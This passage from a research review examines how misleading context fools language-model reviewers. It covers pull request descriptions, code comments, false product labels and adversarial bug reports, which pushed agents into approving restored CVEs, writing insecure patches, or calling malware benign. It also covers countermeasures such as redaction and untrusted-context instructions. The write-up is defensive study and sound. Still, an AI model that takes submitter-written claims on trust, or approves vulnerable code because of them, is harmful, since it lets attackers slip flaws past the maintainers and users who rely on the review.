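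An analyst can also introduce a frame by asking a leading question. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) recorded whether people asked an assistant if an email was phishing, if it was legitimate, or which of the two it was. Agreeable models had biased participants in pilot studies, so the team instructed its assistants to keep an independent view. But the team did not test all three questions on the same email, so the effect of the wording on the model's verdict remains unknown.

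Most other triage studies measure only accuracy. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five approaches on 1,247 alerts from a four-day attack scenario, and each missed at least 40.4% of the attack-related alerts. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-4o-mini tended toward the opposite error, recognising only 32 of 50 false alarms in one dataset and 14 of 30 in another. Canale found that reinforcement learning raised the share of attack alerts of unfamiliar types that a small triage model closed, from 36% to between 43% and 86%, depending on the training run. These results show that models differ in how readily they dismiss alerts, but not whether context would change a particular verdict.

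### Phishing: persuading a person and persuading a model

Scammers use authority, urgency and familiar brands to persuade the recipient of a phishing email. These cues influence how a reader sees the email, but they are also evidence for classifying it. They may affect a screening model quite differently, and could even make the model more suspicious.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of phishing written by language models, cites studies in which people recognised phishing messages based on scarcity more easily, while added authority significantly lowered their detection accuracy. The detector in *Enhancing Phishing Email Identification with Large Language Models* (2025) treats urgent wording as a warning sign, along with senders who imitate a famous brand from a personal address. A phrase that hurries a person into clicking could therefore make such a detector more likely to flag the message. Similar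 wording in a bank's genuine fraud warning could also cause a false alarm.

Neither source measures cognitive bias in a model. A suitable test would keep an email's sender, link and request the same and change only how authoritative or urgent the wording is. It would also need legitimate emails to measure false positives.

A familiar brand could mislead a model as familiar-looking functions can. *Seek and You Shall SOC* (Xu, Gondal et al., 2026) describes scammers who copy a company's real message and replace only the phone number. The paper's system checks such details against references that analysts maintain, and those references override the model when the two conflict. The system detected scams more accurately, but the comparison did not measure the brand's influence on the model. That would require showing the model equivalent messages from well-known and unknown companies.

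### Malware with a reassuring identity

Malware analysis provides the clearest test of a false description outside source code. *ALIBI* extracted properties such as system functions and readable text from 50 malicious Windows programs and asked models whether each program was malicious. Gemini 2.5 Pro called 35 of them malicious. The researchers then falsely labeled those files as a legitimate product, without changing the code that runs. They repeated the test with 40 malicious Linux programs.

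| Model | Windows files called benign | Windows files rated below malicious | Linux files called benign | Linux files downgraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 of 35 | 31 of 35 | 16 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 | 25 of 35 | 0 | 1 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 15 of 35 | 0 | 3 of 40 |

Direct commands hidden in the same Windows files changed none of Gemini's 35 verdicts to benign. This makes it unlikely that just any added text would have produced the main result, and it is the strongest evidence in this area that a plausible claim can succeed where an instruction fails. A repeat of the main test gave 29 benign verdicts, so run-to-run variation cannot explain the result either. Warning Gemini that text in the file might come from an attacker reduced the benign verdicts from 29 to 15.

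The results for GPT and Claude are harder to interpret. The Windows counts start from files that Gemini classified as malicious, and GPT had rated some files only "suspicious" before the change, so some of its 25 lower verdicts may not be downgrades. Among files that GPT still classified as malicious, its stated confidence fell by an average of 0.074 on a 0-to-1 scale. A team that sorts its queue by severity or confidence could therefore examine these files later, even though the model never classified them as safe.

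The researchers suggest that the effect may have been weaker on Linux files because the false identity explained the behaviour of the Windows programs better. They tested no harmless programs, so the effect on false positives is unknown.

Misleading names in code could have a similar effect, but the evidence is more about code comprehension than malware verdicts. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) reports that such names can lead both people and models to confident wrong answers, though reasoning models are more robust. Its warning about harmless-looking names in malware is an inference from that result. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 kept wrong but plausible names when it rewrote deliberately obscured code to make it readable. A person or another model reading the output would then see the misleading name in what looks like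 a clean reconstruction.

### How the model's verdict affects the analyst

A biased model can mislead an analyst without stating a wrong verdict. In Pandey and Bhujang's test, imitating system output caused 96% of the summaries to omit the attack or make it look routine, yet none of those summaries explicitly labelled it "benign".

Automation bias is relying too much on automated output. As Liu and Gao explain, it leads people to follow incorrect advice (an error of commission) or miss a problem that the tool did not flag (an error of omission). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes evidence of it in medical diagnosis and other decisions made with AI, and says that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. Research on SOC analysts is sparse, and *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) says that few studies examine how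 signals such as a model's confidence affect their decisions.

Tariq and colleagues offer some direct evidence from security tasks, although their participants were not professional analysts. Thirty-four people judged emails and 24 judged network records, both alone and with a model. Everyone worked alone first except some of the email group, who started with the model. In the email task, definite phrasing by the model was associated with about 4.8 times the odds that people followed its advice (β = 1.57, p = 0.026). The study did not randomize the phrasing, however, so the model may have used definite phrasing more often for easy emails, where people would have agreed with it anyway.

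Correct advice led people to fix a mistake 14 times in each task. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct answer three times with emails and five times with network records. Only 13% of the model's answers in the network task were wrong, roughly six or seven in total, so people who were right may have abandoned their answer in most of the cases where the model contradicted them.

Banstola and colleagues studied six experienced working analysts, who used a model on 108 tickets over four months. Half of the analysts' final reports were at least 96.7% similar to the model's draft. Analysts kept the model's verdict in 72 tickets (67%), and most of their changes made the verdict less severe. They lowered 8 of the 30 "malicious" verdicts and closed 26 of the 40 "uncertain" cases as benign, but the published counts imply that they accepted all 38 "benign" verdicts.

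These analysts clearly did not copy everything from the model, but the record has no example of an analyst reversing a benign verdict, which is the correction needed if false context leads the model to call an attack benign. The benign verdicts may all have been correct, since most alerts are harmless, but nobody independently checked the 38 tickets. The analysts also chose which tickets to give the model and never judged the same ticket without its draft, so the study cannot distinguish anchoring from justified agreement.

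In 26 tickets, the analysts deleted the model's stated uncertainty before filing the report. They may have had good reasons, as with the tunnelling alerts. But a triage model that later uses those tickets as history will receive firm verdicts with no record of the uncertainty.

Recording people's judgement before they see any advice measures the advice's influence better. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched their answer to agree with the AI 67 times, correcting an error 29 times and abandoning a correct judgement 38 times. The harmful changes make up about 7% of all assessments, but the rate must be higher among those where the AI was wrong. Time pressure did not make these changes more frequent, although it appeared to make the resulting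 errors larger.

Liu and Gao cite research in which asking people to decide before seeing a recommendation also reduced over-reliance. At the university SOC, analysts usually started the model's investigation and waited for its draft. Requiring them to reach their own verdict first would reduce the time the model saves, estimated at 30–50% of ticket time for its most frequent users.

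## Tests and incidents that show whether attackers can exploit the biases

An attacker can exploit a bias only if they control some of the context the model reads, the model's verdict affects what happens next, and no later check catches the mistake. Anyone who opens a pull request on an open-source project meets the first condition by writing the description. The other two depend on the project. Misleading the model removes one safeguard among several if a maintainer reads every change closely and thorough tests run before the merge, but it may remove the only one if the project merges whatever the model approves.

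Researchers have mostly tested the first two conditions. They usually count a model's wrong verdicts on isolated copies of code, so they don't measure how many of the harmful changes a person would have stopped.

### Fifteen kinds of description for restored vulnerabilities

*SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) measured how often review agents approve a pull request that brings back a known vulnerability. The team reversed 150 public fixes from ten common weakness classes to restore the original flaws. Two language models then wrote titles and descriptions in 15 styles, which gave 2,250 pull requests. The team kept 1,062 of these for the main test.

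Eight agents reviewed these pull requests. Each could read the diff, search the project's files and look at other recent pull requests before deciding. The team had merged the earlier commits into one, so the agents could not find the original fix in the project's history.

The refusal rate is the share of harmful pull requests that an agent rejects. The security-reason rate counts only rejections that identify the security flaw, because an agent can also reject a change for poor style or a missing test. The team used another language model to determine whether the agents' explanations identified the flaw, and spot-checked the results.

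Agents running on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Zhipu AI's GLM-5 refused roughly 70% or more of the pull requests with every style of description. The other five agents, running on DeepSeek V4-Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2.5, Grok Code Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, had refusal rates that were about 20 percentage points lower on average and varied much more with the description.

| What the description offers | Can the agent check it? | Result |
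|---|---|---|
| Routine work, such as a clean-up that changes no behaviour | Yes, against the diff | Agents often noticed that the diff contradicted the description |
| A technical reason, such as a check that other code makes redundant | Yes, by searching the project | Weaker agents often repeated the reason without searching |
| Outside support, such as an earlier approval or another program's requirements | No | For two of these styles, weaker agents refused fewer than 35% |
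| Urgency, dense jargon or authorship by an AI | Partly | For emotional urgency, Grok Code Fast refused 10% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 80% |

The agents were most likely to approve a change when they could not check the reason for it. Similarly, Liu and Gao's models often accepted false assurances that they could have disproved. A report of an earlier approval can be informative, but it does not replace checking the diff when the diff contains the answer.

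The agents did best on SQL injection. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had security-reason rates above 80% for this class and for code injection, in which an attacker gets the program to run code the attacker chose. For use after free, the rates were only 30% and 20%. Use after free was the hardest class to detect, but the scoring exaggerated the difference. Agents often described a memory error correctly without explaining how an attacker could use it, and the judging model gave no credit for this. Such a description can still give a maintainer good reason to stop a change, for example if it says that the change removes a bounds check and causes out-of-bounds reads.

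### What the refusal rates can and cannot show

Of 2,250 pull requests, Melo and colleagues kept only the 47% that at least one of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano had approved in a preliminary run. They excluded the 1,188 that both models had rejected, so the refusal rates describe difficult cases and would probably be higher on the full set.

The same two models are among the eight in the main test. The team kept only cases that at least one of the two had approved in the preliminary run, so their refusal rates on those cases in that run could not both exceed 50%. Their low scores therefore partly reflect how the team chose the cases, which makes comparing them with the other six models unfair.

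The filter also probably makes the differences between description styles look smaller than they are. The team originally paired every change with every style, but filtering left each style with a different mix of changes. More cases survived when the description cited an earlier approval than when it presented the change as a clean-up. The remaining clean-up cases had fooled a model even with a weak justification, so their flaws are probably harder to spot.

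Another limit is that the prompt for reviewing the pull request does not mention security. Melo and colleagues left it out to see whether the agent would raise security concerns without a reminder. Some real projects, such as strapi, do remind the agent. An agent with a security checklist might refuse more of these changes, but *SEVRA-BENCH* does not measure how many more.

The most serious gap in *SEVRA-BENCH* is the lack of a clear neutral description. Suppose an agent approves 60% of the harmful changes when the description cites an earlier approval. If it would approve only 20% with a plain description, the citation has a large effect, but if it would approve 58%, the agent is mostly just missing the flaws. One of the 15 styles comes close to a neutral control, but the paper describes it inconsistently. The appendix calls it a sentence or two of bland maintenance language, while the main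 text says that it presents passing tests as proof of safety. Only the first would serve as a control. A high approval rate therefore shows that an agent lets vulnerable code through, but doesn't by itself demonstrate a framing effect.

Comparing a model's decisions on the same change under different descriptions gives better evidence. GLM-5 refused changes least often when the description cited an earlier approval. Of the changes it approved with that kind of description, it rejected more than 80% under other descriptions. In one case, its review described a diff as removing critical security features under false pretences, and it then approved the identical diff as a correct clean-up.

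The 80% figure is less conclusive than it seems because GLM-5 rejected most pull requests anyway and each review ran only once. An agent that rejected 80% of changes at random would also reject, on a second review, about 80% of the changes it had first approved. The low refusal rate for that one style is harder to explain by chance.

The agents that resisted best did so in different ways. GPT-5.5 used its tools heavily and rejected many changes that did not match their descriptions, though it still approved some that came with a coherent technical explanation. Opus 4.7 called the description a fabricated justification or an attempt at manipulation in about a quarter of its reviews, while GPT-5.5 did so in fewer than 1%. An agent can therefore resist a misleading description without recognising it as an attack.

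The vulnerabilities were public, so the models could have seen the original reports or fixes in training, which may also have helped the agents. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest that agents might do worse on unpublished vulnerabilities.

### Review tools as real projects configure them

Alexopoulos and colleagues reversed the fixes for 33 CVEs in 20 open-source projects. They first submitted each change with a plain description that named only the changed files, a control that *SEVRA-BENCH* lacks. Claude Code reviewed 17 of the changes and CodeRabbit, a commercial review service, reviewed 16.

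All the projects already used one of these tools, and they had between 314 and about 71,000 GitHub stars. The team worked on private copies. Claude Code ran with each project's own review prompt and could read the project's history and search the web, but it could not run the code. Two researchers classified each review as an approval, a rejection or unclear, and chose the most cautious label when they disagreed.

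With the plain description, Claude Code rejected 16 of 17 changes and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of 16. The one change Claude Code approved restored a flaw that affects only a configuration the project advises against. A bug in CodeRabbit's review process caused its three approvals. The team reported the bug to the company and withheld the details. When the researchers simulated a fix, CodeRabbit rejected all three changes in each of five repeats.

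These verdicts were fairly stable. The team repeated the review ten times for each of the 29 rejected changes and got 18 approvals in 290 reviews, or about 6%. Of the 29 changes, 25 were rejected all ten times. An attacker who resubmits the same change would therefore seldom succeed.

The team then tried three kinds of stock persuasive phrases: appeals to authority, assertions that the code is correct, and misleading accounts of what it does. Moon and colleagues had found that similar cues shift the verdicts of models judging contest programs. The team ran 264 tests, covering eight combinations of phrases for each of the 33 vulnerabilities. Only one change that had failed review with the plain description now passed, and when the test was repeated five times, CodeRabbit rejected the change every time.

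Sometimes the phrases made approval less likely. Claude Code approved one change when it had a plain description but rejected it when the description claimed that the change added a protection the code actually removed. In another review, it wrote that security engineers would not need to assert their credentials in code comments. In a third, it cited the project's security policy against the change. These attacks failed mostly because the reviewer compared the description with something else it could read.

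Adaptive attackers did much better. When the team tailored the text to a reviewer's responses, the tools approved 32 of the 33 changes, including the four that had passed with a plain description. In repeat reviews, Claude Code approved the successful versions 76% of the time and CodeRabbit approved them 66% of the time. The rate for rejected plain versions was 6%, so chance cannot explain the result.

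The figure measures more than cognitive bias, because in at least one CodeRabbit case the added text misled an automated search that the tool used to verify the code. The one attack that failed involved a function that runs text as code, which CodeRabbit flagged in every review, whatever the description claimed. Other models were also harder to sway about flaws with a recognisable form.

Alexopoulos and colleagues did not test human reviewers, although they expect the text would make people suspicious. The 32 approvals therefore show that an attacker can defeat the automated check, but not that 32 projects would have merged the code.

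An earlier version of the paper, which Melo and colleagues cite as *Measuring and exploiting contextual bias in LLM-assisted security code review*, covered different tools and reported different figures. Success rates quoted under that title may therefore not match those in the revised study.

### Why fixed text worked in one test and failed in another

Several differences could explain why prepared descriptions often worked on the weaker agents in *SEVRA-BENCH* but almost never on the real review tools. Melo and colleagues had a model tailor each description to its change, whereas Alexopoulos and colleagues used the same phrases for every change in this part of their study. The real tools also had more information to check the descriptions against. Claude Code could see the project's history, including the fix the attacker was undoing, and its prompts came from projects that wanted reviews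 of their own code. *SEVRA-BENCH* had also already dropped the pull requests that both preliminary reviewers rejected.

A fair comparison would give the same agents the same changes, with plain, stock and individually written descriptions. Nobody appears to have published one.

Shahriar and colleagues tested fixed text in a simpler setting. They built a simulated scanner that received a C or C++ function in a pull request with an author, title, description and commit message. The attacker did not know which model the scanner used and never saw its verdicts. The team tried three reassuring signals: a respected author, a remark about the benefits of recognising safe code, and a list of checks the code had supposedly passed. None contained instructions for the model, so this is a test of bias rather than prompt injection.

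The success rate is the share of previously detected vulnerabilities that the model called safe once the signal was present. These are the results, in per cent, without any defence.

| Model | Respected author | Benefits of recognising safe code | Passed checks | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 23.4 | 63.5 | 42.5 | 92.9 |
| Llama 3.3 | 21.5 | 76.9 | 67.4 | 97.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 33.1 | 91.9 | 52.7 | 92.6 |
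| Qwen3 Coder | 14.7 | 89.8 | 28.3 | 88.7 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 4.5 | 50.3 | 49.4 | 74.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.0 | 33.0 | 17.0 | 15.8 |
| GPT 5.2 | 6.2 | 31.7 | 10.3 | 33.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.0 | 25.1 | 5.9 | 45.5 |

The remark about recognising safe code was the most effective single signal for every model. In the team's controlled experiment, the remark was in the reviewer's instructions. Here it was in the pull request description, and it still suppressed between a quarter and nine-tenths of the detections. A contributor can therefore create this framing effect without access to the prompt, at least in a scanner that places the description next to the code.

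Combining the signals usually strengthened the attack, but against Claude all three together worked less well than any one alone. Shahriar and colleagues also tested the signals in pairs, and no pair worked better than the stronger of its two signals. They conclude that combined signals dilute one another in this model. Claude might also have treated so much reassurance as suspicious, as Claude Code sometimes did with stock phrases, but the experiment does not test that explanation.

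The success rate counts only lost detections because it starts with vulnerabilities that the model had already detected. For example, a distinguished author raised Claude's recall in the controlled experiment, yet in the scanner Claude lost 23% of its detections with a respected author. These results can both be true if Claude also detected flaws that it had previously missed, which the success rate leaves out. Ordinary variation between runs also adds to the count, which matters most for the lower figures in the table.

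The comparison prompt contained no pull request information, so some of the effect could come from the longer prompt or the mere presence of an author and a description. A neutral but realistic pull request would have been a better control.

Shahriar and colleagues also assume an attacker with unusual access, who can commit to the project under another person's name. They cite research in which 95.4% of users did not sign their commits, a step that would let others verify the author. A platform that checks identities would block the forged author but not the other two signals.

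As in the controlled experiment, the models saw only single functions, and they were poor at telling vulnerable code from safe code in this collection even without an attack. The 97.2% figure would therefore be a poor estimate for an agent that can inspect the whole project. It is more relevant to a tool that sends a short piece of code and its description to a model in a single request.

### Bug reports that mislead automated repair

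Some tools change code as well as judge it. An automated program repair system reads a bug report, writes a patch and may open a pull request. Anyone who can file a report on a public project can therefore influence what the system writes.

Przymus, Happe and Cito (2025), in *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, tested this with 51 misleading bug reports. They ran SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, with Claude Sonnet 4 on isolated copies of five well-known Python projects, including Django and Flask. Two security specialists checked whether each patch did what the attacker wanted.

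| Aim of the report | Reports | Patches that served the aim |
|---|---|---|
| Undo the fix for a CVE | 14 | 13 |
| Add insecure code | 14 | 10 |
| Leak secrets or run code during testing | 10 | 10 |
| Waste computing time or reviewers' attention | 13 | 13 |

The agent produced a patch for every report, and 46 of the 51 patches (90%) served the attacker's aim. Of the 38 reports meant to cause a security problem, 33 succeeded.

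The result measures something broader than cognitive bias. A repair agent exists to make the changes people request, and some reports simply told it which code to remove or asked for an unrelated task. Others also relied on a false premise, such as the claim that a security fix was really a fault. Przymus and colleagues did not compare these with plain requests for the same changes, which the agent might also have followed, so nobody can tell how much the false premise added.

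The study has more evidence than most on later checks. The projects' own tests clearly failed for 12 of the 51 patches, and 35 caused no new failures. Tests did best on the 14 reports aimed at CVE fixes, where seven patches clearly failed. CodeQL, which searches code for known kinds of vulnerability, flagged none of the 51.

GitHub Copilot's automatic review produced at least one security comment on 30 patches. Only one comment was in the high-confidence section, which users see directly. Many of the others were among low-confidence comments that users have to open, so a hurried maintainer could miss them. The specialists found the reports plausible at first glance but thought a person who investigated further would stop most of the attacks.

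Such attacks are also cheap. A misleading report cost about $0.0003 to generate, while the agent spent an average of $0.87, nearly 3,000 times as much, trying to fix the supposed bug. An attacker can therefore cost a project money even if their patches never reach it.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

None of these studies reports a confirmed breach in which a biasing claim alone led a deployed model to pass harmful code. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because a successful attack would look like an ordinary missed vulnerability. To discover what went wrong, a project would need to have kept the description, the model's verdict and its reasons.

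The cases that the studies do mention involve either people or explicit instructions.

| Case | What the attacker or researcher did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "Hypocrite commits" to Linux, 2021 | University of Minnesota researchers presented deliberately vulnerable patches as genuine contributions | The patches partly got past human reviewers |
| XZ Utils backdoor, 2024 | A trusted maintainer disguised malicious code as routine maintenance | Malicious code entered a widely used program |
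| Crafted tickets in Atlassian's Jira | Attackers reportedly used the tickets to trigger actions by an AI system | Przymus and colleagues call it a real attack but name no victim |
| GitLab's assistant, GitHub Copilot and OpenHands | Prompt injection | Demonstrated vulnerabilities |
| Claude Code Security Review | Prompt injection | A demonstration against a review agent |

The two older cases are the closest to bias exploitation, which is why Alexopoulos and colleagues cite them. In both, a reassuring presentation helped harmful code get past people who could have examined it. These cases make a similar attempt against a model plausible, but they do not show that a model would have made the same mistake.

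Attackers may also have easier options than persuasion. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* reports that some scanning tools have fixed rules that drop a finding or skip a whole file when the code contains certain markers, so an attacker doesn't need to influence a model's judgement. Based on Thornton's results and the RepoAudit test, the paper also suggests that text aimed at how a tool processes the model's answer works better than text arguing that the code is safe. This reading is tentative because the two tests used different models, languages and code.

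Outside security review, Shahriar and colleagues cite research in which cognitive biases helped people bypass the safety restrictions of language models.

### Misleading an AI intruder

Defenders can also exploit these biases when an attacker uses a language model to run an intrusion. The model has to choose which targets and clues to pursue, and the defenders control what it finds on their systems.

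The software security company GrammaTech describes one test of this idea in *Comparing the Cognitive Vulnerabilities of Human and AI Based Penetration Testers*. Organisations hire penetration testers to attack their systems and find weaknesses. GrammaTech gave human testers and an agent based on a language model the same simulated attacks and looked for 13 biases, including framing and anchoring.

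The agent showed stronger base rate neglect than the people did. It reacted to immediate signals in the system and ignored how likely something was in general. A defender might exploit this with a convincing sign of a rare but valuable target, though GrammaTech does not report testing that trap.

Some traps designed for people failed against the agent because it read web pages differently. One was meant to interrupt the attack with a sharply worded warning that appeared when a human tester took a certain action. The agent read all of the source code as soon as the page loaded, so it saw the warning too early for the warning to work. Another trap measured whether testers opened a hidden part of a page, but the agent had already read that part without opening it.

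GrammaTech's undated account omits success rates, the model's name and the number of human participants. It supports testing such traps on AI agents before relying on them, but it can't be used to estimate how often they would work.

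## Removing, separating or discounting the biasing context

The simplest countermeasure is to delete the biasing text before it reaches the reviewing model.

### Deleting the description, commit messages and comments

Alexopoulos and colleagues tried removing the biasing context for the 32 restored vulnerabilities that their tailored text had got past Claude Code and CodeRabbit. They first deleted only the pull request description. If the tool still did not reject the change, they also deleted the commit message and the code comments.

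| What the team deleted | Rejected by Claude Code | Rejected by CodeRabbit |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 12 of 17 | 4 of 15 |
| Description, commit message and comments | 16 of 17 | 12 of 15 |

Deleting the description restored detection in 16 of the 32 cases, and deleting the rest restored it in 12 of the remaining 16. The last four changes had also gone undetected with a plain description, so the biasing text did not cause those misses and deleting it could not help.

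Deleting only the description may have had no effect on CodeRabbit. When the team repeated CodeRabbit's reviews of the successful versions without deleting anything, it withheld approval 34% of the time. With the description deleted, it withheld approval in 6 of 15 cases (40%), with four rejections and two unclear verdicts. The deletion made a real difference for Claude Code, which withheld approval in 24% of the repeats with nothing deleted and in 13 of 17 cases (76%) without the description.

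The team also tested the commit message and the comments separately, by deleting the description and one of the two. Claude Code again approved only the one change it had approved from the start. CodeRabbit approved one extra change when the comments remained and a different one when the commit message remained. Either can therefore be enough to mislead CodeRabbit, so a redaction tool should cover the description, the commit message and the comments.

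Full redaction makes an attacker's pull request very close to the plain version, and the tools had already rejected 29 of the 33 plain versions, so the success of redaction was predictable. The team redacted only malicious pull requests, and nobody has reported how many honest changes the same tools would reject, or how much worse their other comments would become, without the contributor's explanation.

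A reviewer may need that explanation to judge a change correctly. Suppose a diff deletes a check on user input. The contributor may have moved the check to a layer that every request passes through, or the project may have decided to accept a wider range of input. A reviewer that sees only the diff can work out what the new code does, but often not what it is supposed to do. It may then raise a false alarm about a sound clean-up, or miss a bug where the code doesn't do what its author intended.

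Redaction also removes lies that would have exposed an attacker. In one case, Claude Code noticed that a description contradicted its diff and rejected a change it had otherwise approved.

Shahriar and colleagues discuss the drawbacks of redaction but did not test it. Author identity and branch names are easy to drop because they contain little information about the code, although the author signal was generally the weakest in their attack. Removing descriptions and commit messages matters more because they carried the stronger signals, but it is also riskier because they often explain a change's purpose and assumptions.

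Some evidence for hiding authorship comes from outside security. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models assess 4,800 statements on social, political and health topics. The models agreed closely when the source was hidden, but agreement broke down when the prompt attributed the same statements to another model or to a person of a stated nationality. Because the statements did not change, the attribution must have caused the disagreement, though agreement does not show that the assessments were accurate.

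In a separate test, Thornton deleted the code comments from his vulnerable programs before four commercial models reviewed them. The first column gives detection with the comments' false assurances left in.

| Model | Comments present | Comments deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.9% | 95.9% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 93.0% | 89.0% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 92.0% | 91.0% |

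Thornton concludes that deleting comments harms weaker models by removing helpful context, and he advises against it. The evidence is thin and rests mainly on DeepSeek, whose four-point difference between commented and uncommented code was not statistically significant in his main experiment. The two columns also appear to cover different material. His 4,646 defence reviews come to about 290 per model and defence, but there are only 100 programs, so the reviews must include several versions of the comments, some of which exist only for the 30 easier programs. Differences of a few points in this table are therefore weak evidence for or against deletion.

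### Telling the model to ignore the context

A tool can leave the biasing text in place and instruct the model not to rely on it. This adds very little overhead, and the model can still use the text's explanation of the change. According to Shahriar and colleagues, PR-Agent already tells its model that pull request descriptions and commit messages may be unreliable.

They tested two such instructions against their combined attack, which used a respected author, a remark about the benefits of recognising safe code and a list of passed checks. The weaker instruction told the model to judge the code by its logic and not to let metadata or comments influence it. The stronger one named each kind of context, said that the code's submitter had written all of that context, and warned that it might be adversarial. The table gives the percentage of previously detected vulnerabilities that each model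 then called safe.

| Model | No instruction | Weaker instruction | Stronger instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 92.91 | 88.19 | 88.45 |
| Llama 3.3 | 97.23 | 87.01 | 69.23 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 92.57 | 83.11 | 49.32 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 88.70 | 87.01 | 67.80 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 74.72 | 64.33 | 39.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.76 | 20.91 | 24.55 |
| GPT 5.2 | 33.06 | 17.62 | 8.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.48 | 27.13 | 5.94 |

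The stronger instruction worked well for GPT and Gemini. It also helped four of the five open models, but the best of them still lost 39% of its detections, and Llama 4 barely improved.

For Claude, both instructions made the attack more successful. The percentages correspond to 52 lost detections out of 330 without an instruction and 81 with the stronger one. Even if the two sets of missed vulnerabilities did not overlap, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 80 tries. Shahriar and colleagues do not explain the increase. Perhaps the added context had also made Claude more suspicious, as naming any author did in their controlled experiment, and the instruction removed this suspicion along with the reassurance.

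The success rates could also make the instructions look better than they are. A model that flags everything misses nothing, and Shahriar and colleagues give no false positive rates for the protected scanner. The stronger instruction is itself an alarming context, and in their main experiment alarming contexts raised false positives about as much as recall. Some of the improvement in GPT and Gemini may therefore come from flagging more code overall. An operator can check this by running the scanner with the same instruction on harmless changes.

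Thornton's results are similar in direction to those for GPT and Gemini, on a much smaller scale. Under an ordinary review prompt, false comments caused the commercial models he tested to miss 14 vulnerabilities. That number fell to 4 when the prompt told the models to treat all comments as untrusted, and to 10 when it made them trace how data moves through the program. He did not measure false positives either.

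Instructing a model to ignore earlier verdicts and scores has had mixed results. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* reports that neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard metadata reduced the effect of an earlier score, though both were tested on only one combination of model and task. The warning somewhat improved accuracy in a separate classification experiment. Code review was the least affected of the four kinds of work tested. An earlier low score lowered the new score by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale in code review, compared with about 0.3 in the other three. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* cites a study in which stronger GPT models still showed anchoring when explicitly told to ignore the anchor.

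The same kind of debiasing instruction can reduce one bias and worsen another. In *CogBias* (2026), which used general judgement questions, such instructions raised the average accuracy of three models by 6.6 percentage points for framing but lowered it by 13.4 points for the halo effect. An operator who tests an instruction only against reassuring task wording could therefore miss that it makes the model more sensitive to the author's name.

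### Judging the code first and reading the context afterwards

A system can hide the description during one stage of a review and use it in a later one. Shahriar and colleagues suggest hiding the description and commit message while a model judges the code's security, then using them to judge whether the code does what its author intended. They have not tested this.

A full version could have two stages. In the first, a model sees the diff and the project's files and records its verdict and reasons. In the second, a separate session receives the description and looks for the code that supports each claim in it. This second reviewer may add concerns based on the description, but may remove an earlier concern only by pointing to code that resolves it. For the deleted input check, the assertion that another layer performs the check would not be enough, and the reviewer would have to find that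 layer and confirm that every request passes through it.

This too is a proposal, but there is evidence for one part of it. In Liu and Gao's study, deepseek-chat let most false assurances pass in an ordinary review but refuted most of them when its task was to check them. It also rejected many true warnings, so the second stage should not be able to dismiss a concern from the first solely because the model rejects it.

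The stages need separate sessions because a model's first verdict can become an anchor for its second. The experiments in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* included an industry classification task with human-assigned labels. Showing the judges an earlier wrong label blocked 48% of error corrections and changed 10.18% of correct judgements to the wrong label. A second reviewer that sees an earlier "safe" verdict may therefore confirm it even when it is wrong.

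The closest existing test of separate inputs is Thornton's dual-pass review. Each of four models reviewed every program once with its comments and once without them, and the system kept every vulnerability found in either pass. Detection was 96.1%, and the second pass recovered 20 of 57 vulnerabilities that an ordinary review had missed. (The published detection rates imply only about 30 misses for these models, so it is unclear how he arrived at 57.) The method doubles the cost. Keeping every finding can never lower detection, but it can add false alarms, which the test could not measure because it included no harmless programs.

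To see how large that drawback could be, suppose two reviewers each have a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 40%, and their errors are unrelated.

| Rule for flagging a change | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 80% | 40% |
| Either reviewer flags it | 96% | 64% |
| Both reviewers flag it | 64% | 16% |

If the two reviewers always make the same errors, all three rows are identical and the second review adds nothing. Real reviewers fall somewhere between these cases. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that asking a judge repeatedly and pooling the answers adds little when the errors are correlated. Two tools built on the same base model may well have correlated errors. Giving the reviewers different inputs removes the description as a shared cause of error, but leaves any difficulty they both have with the code.

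### Checks that do not read the description

Some checks cannot respond to a persuasive description because they never use it. They have blind spots of their own.

| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis, which searches code for known kinds of flaw without running it | Recognisable flaws that a model dismissed after reading a reassurance | Flaws that no rule describes, such as a wrong decision about who may see a record |
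| Tests that run the code | Changed behaviour, including familiar-looking functions that a model misread | Behaviour that no test exercises |
| Verified authorship | Forged names | False claims or harmful code from the real account holder |
| Human approval | Changes that make no sense for the project, and unsupported claims | Subtle flaws, especially if the person relies on the model's verdict |

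Thornton inserted a static analysis tool's findings into the prompt and asked the model to verify them. This was the most effective of his four automated defences. It reached 96.9% detection, recovered 27 of the 57 missed vulnerabilities and required only a single review. Another of the four used about 30 rules to spot suspicious comments and warn the model about them, but it recovered none of the 57. According to Thornton, comments had not caused those misses, so a warning about comments could not correct them.

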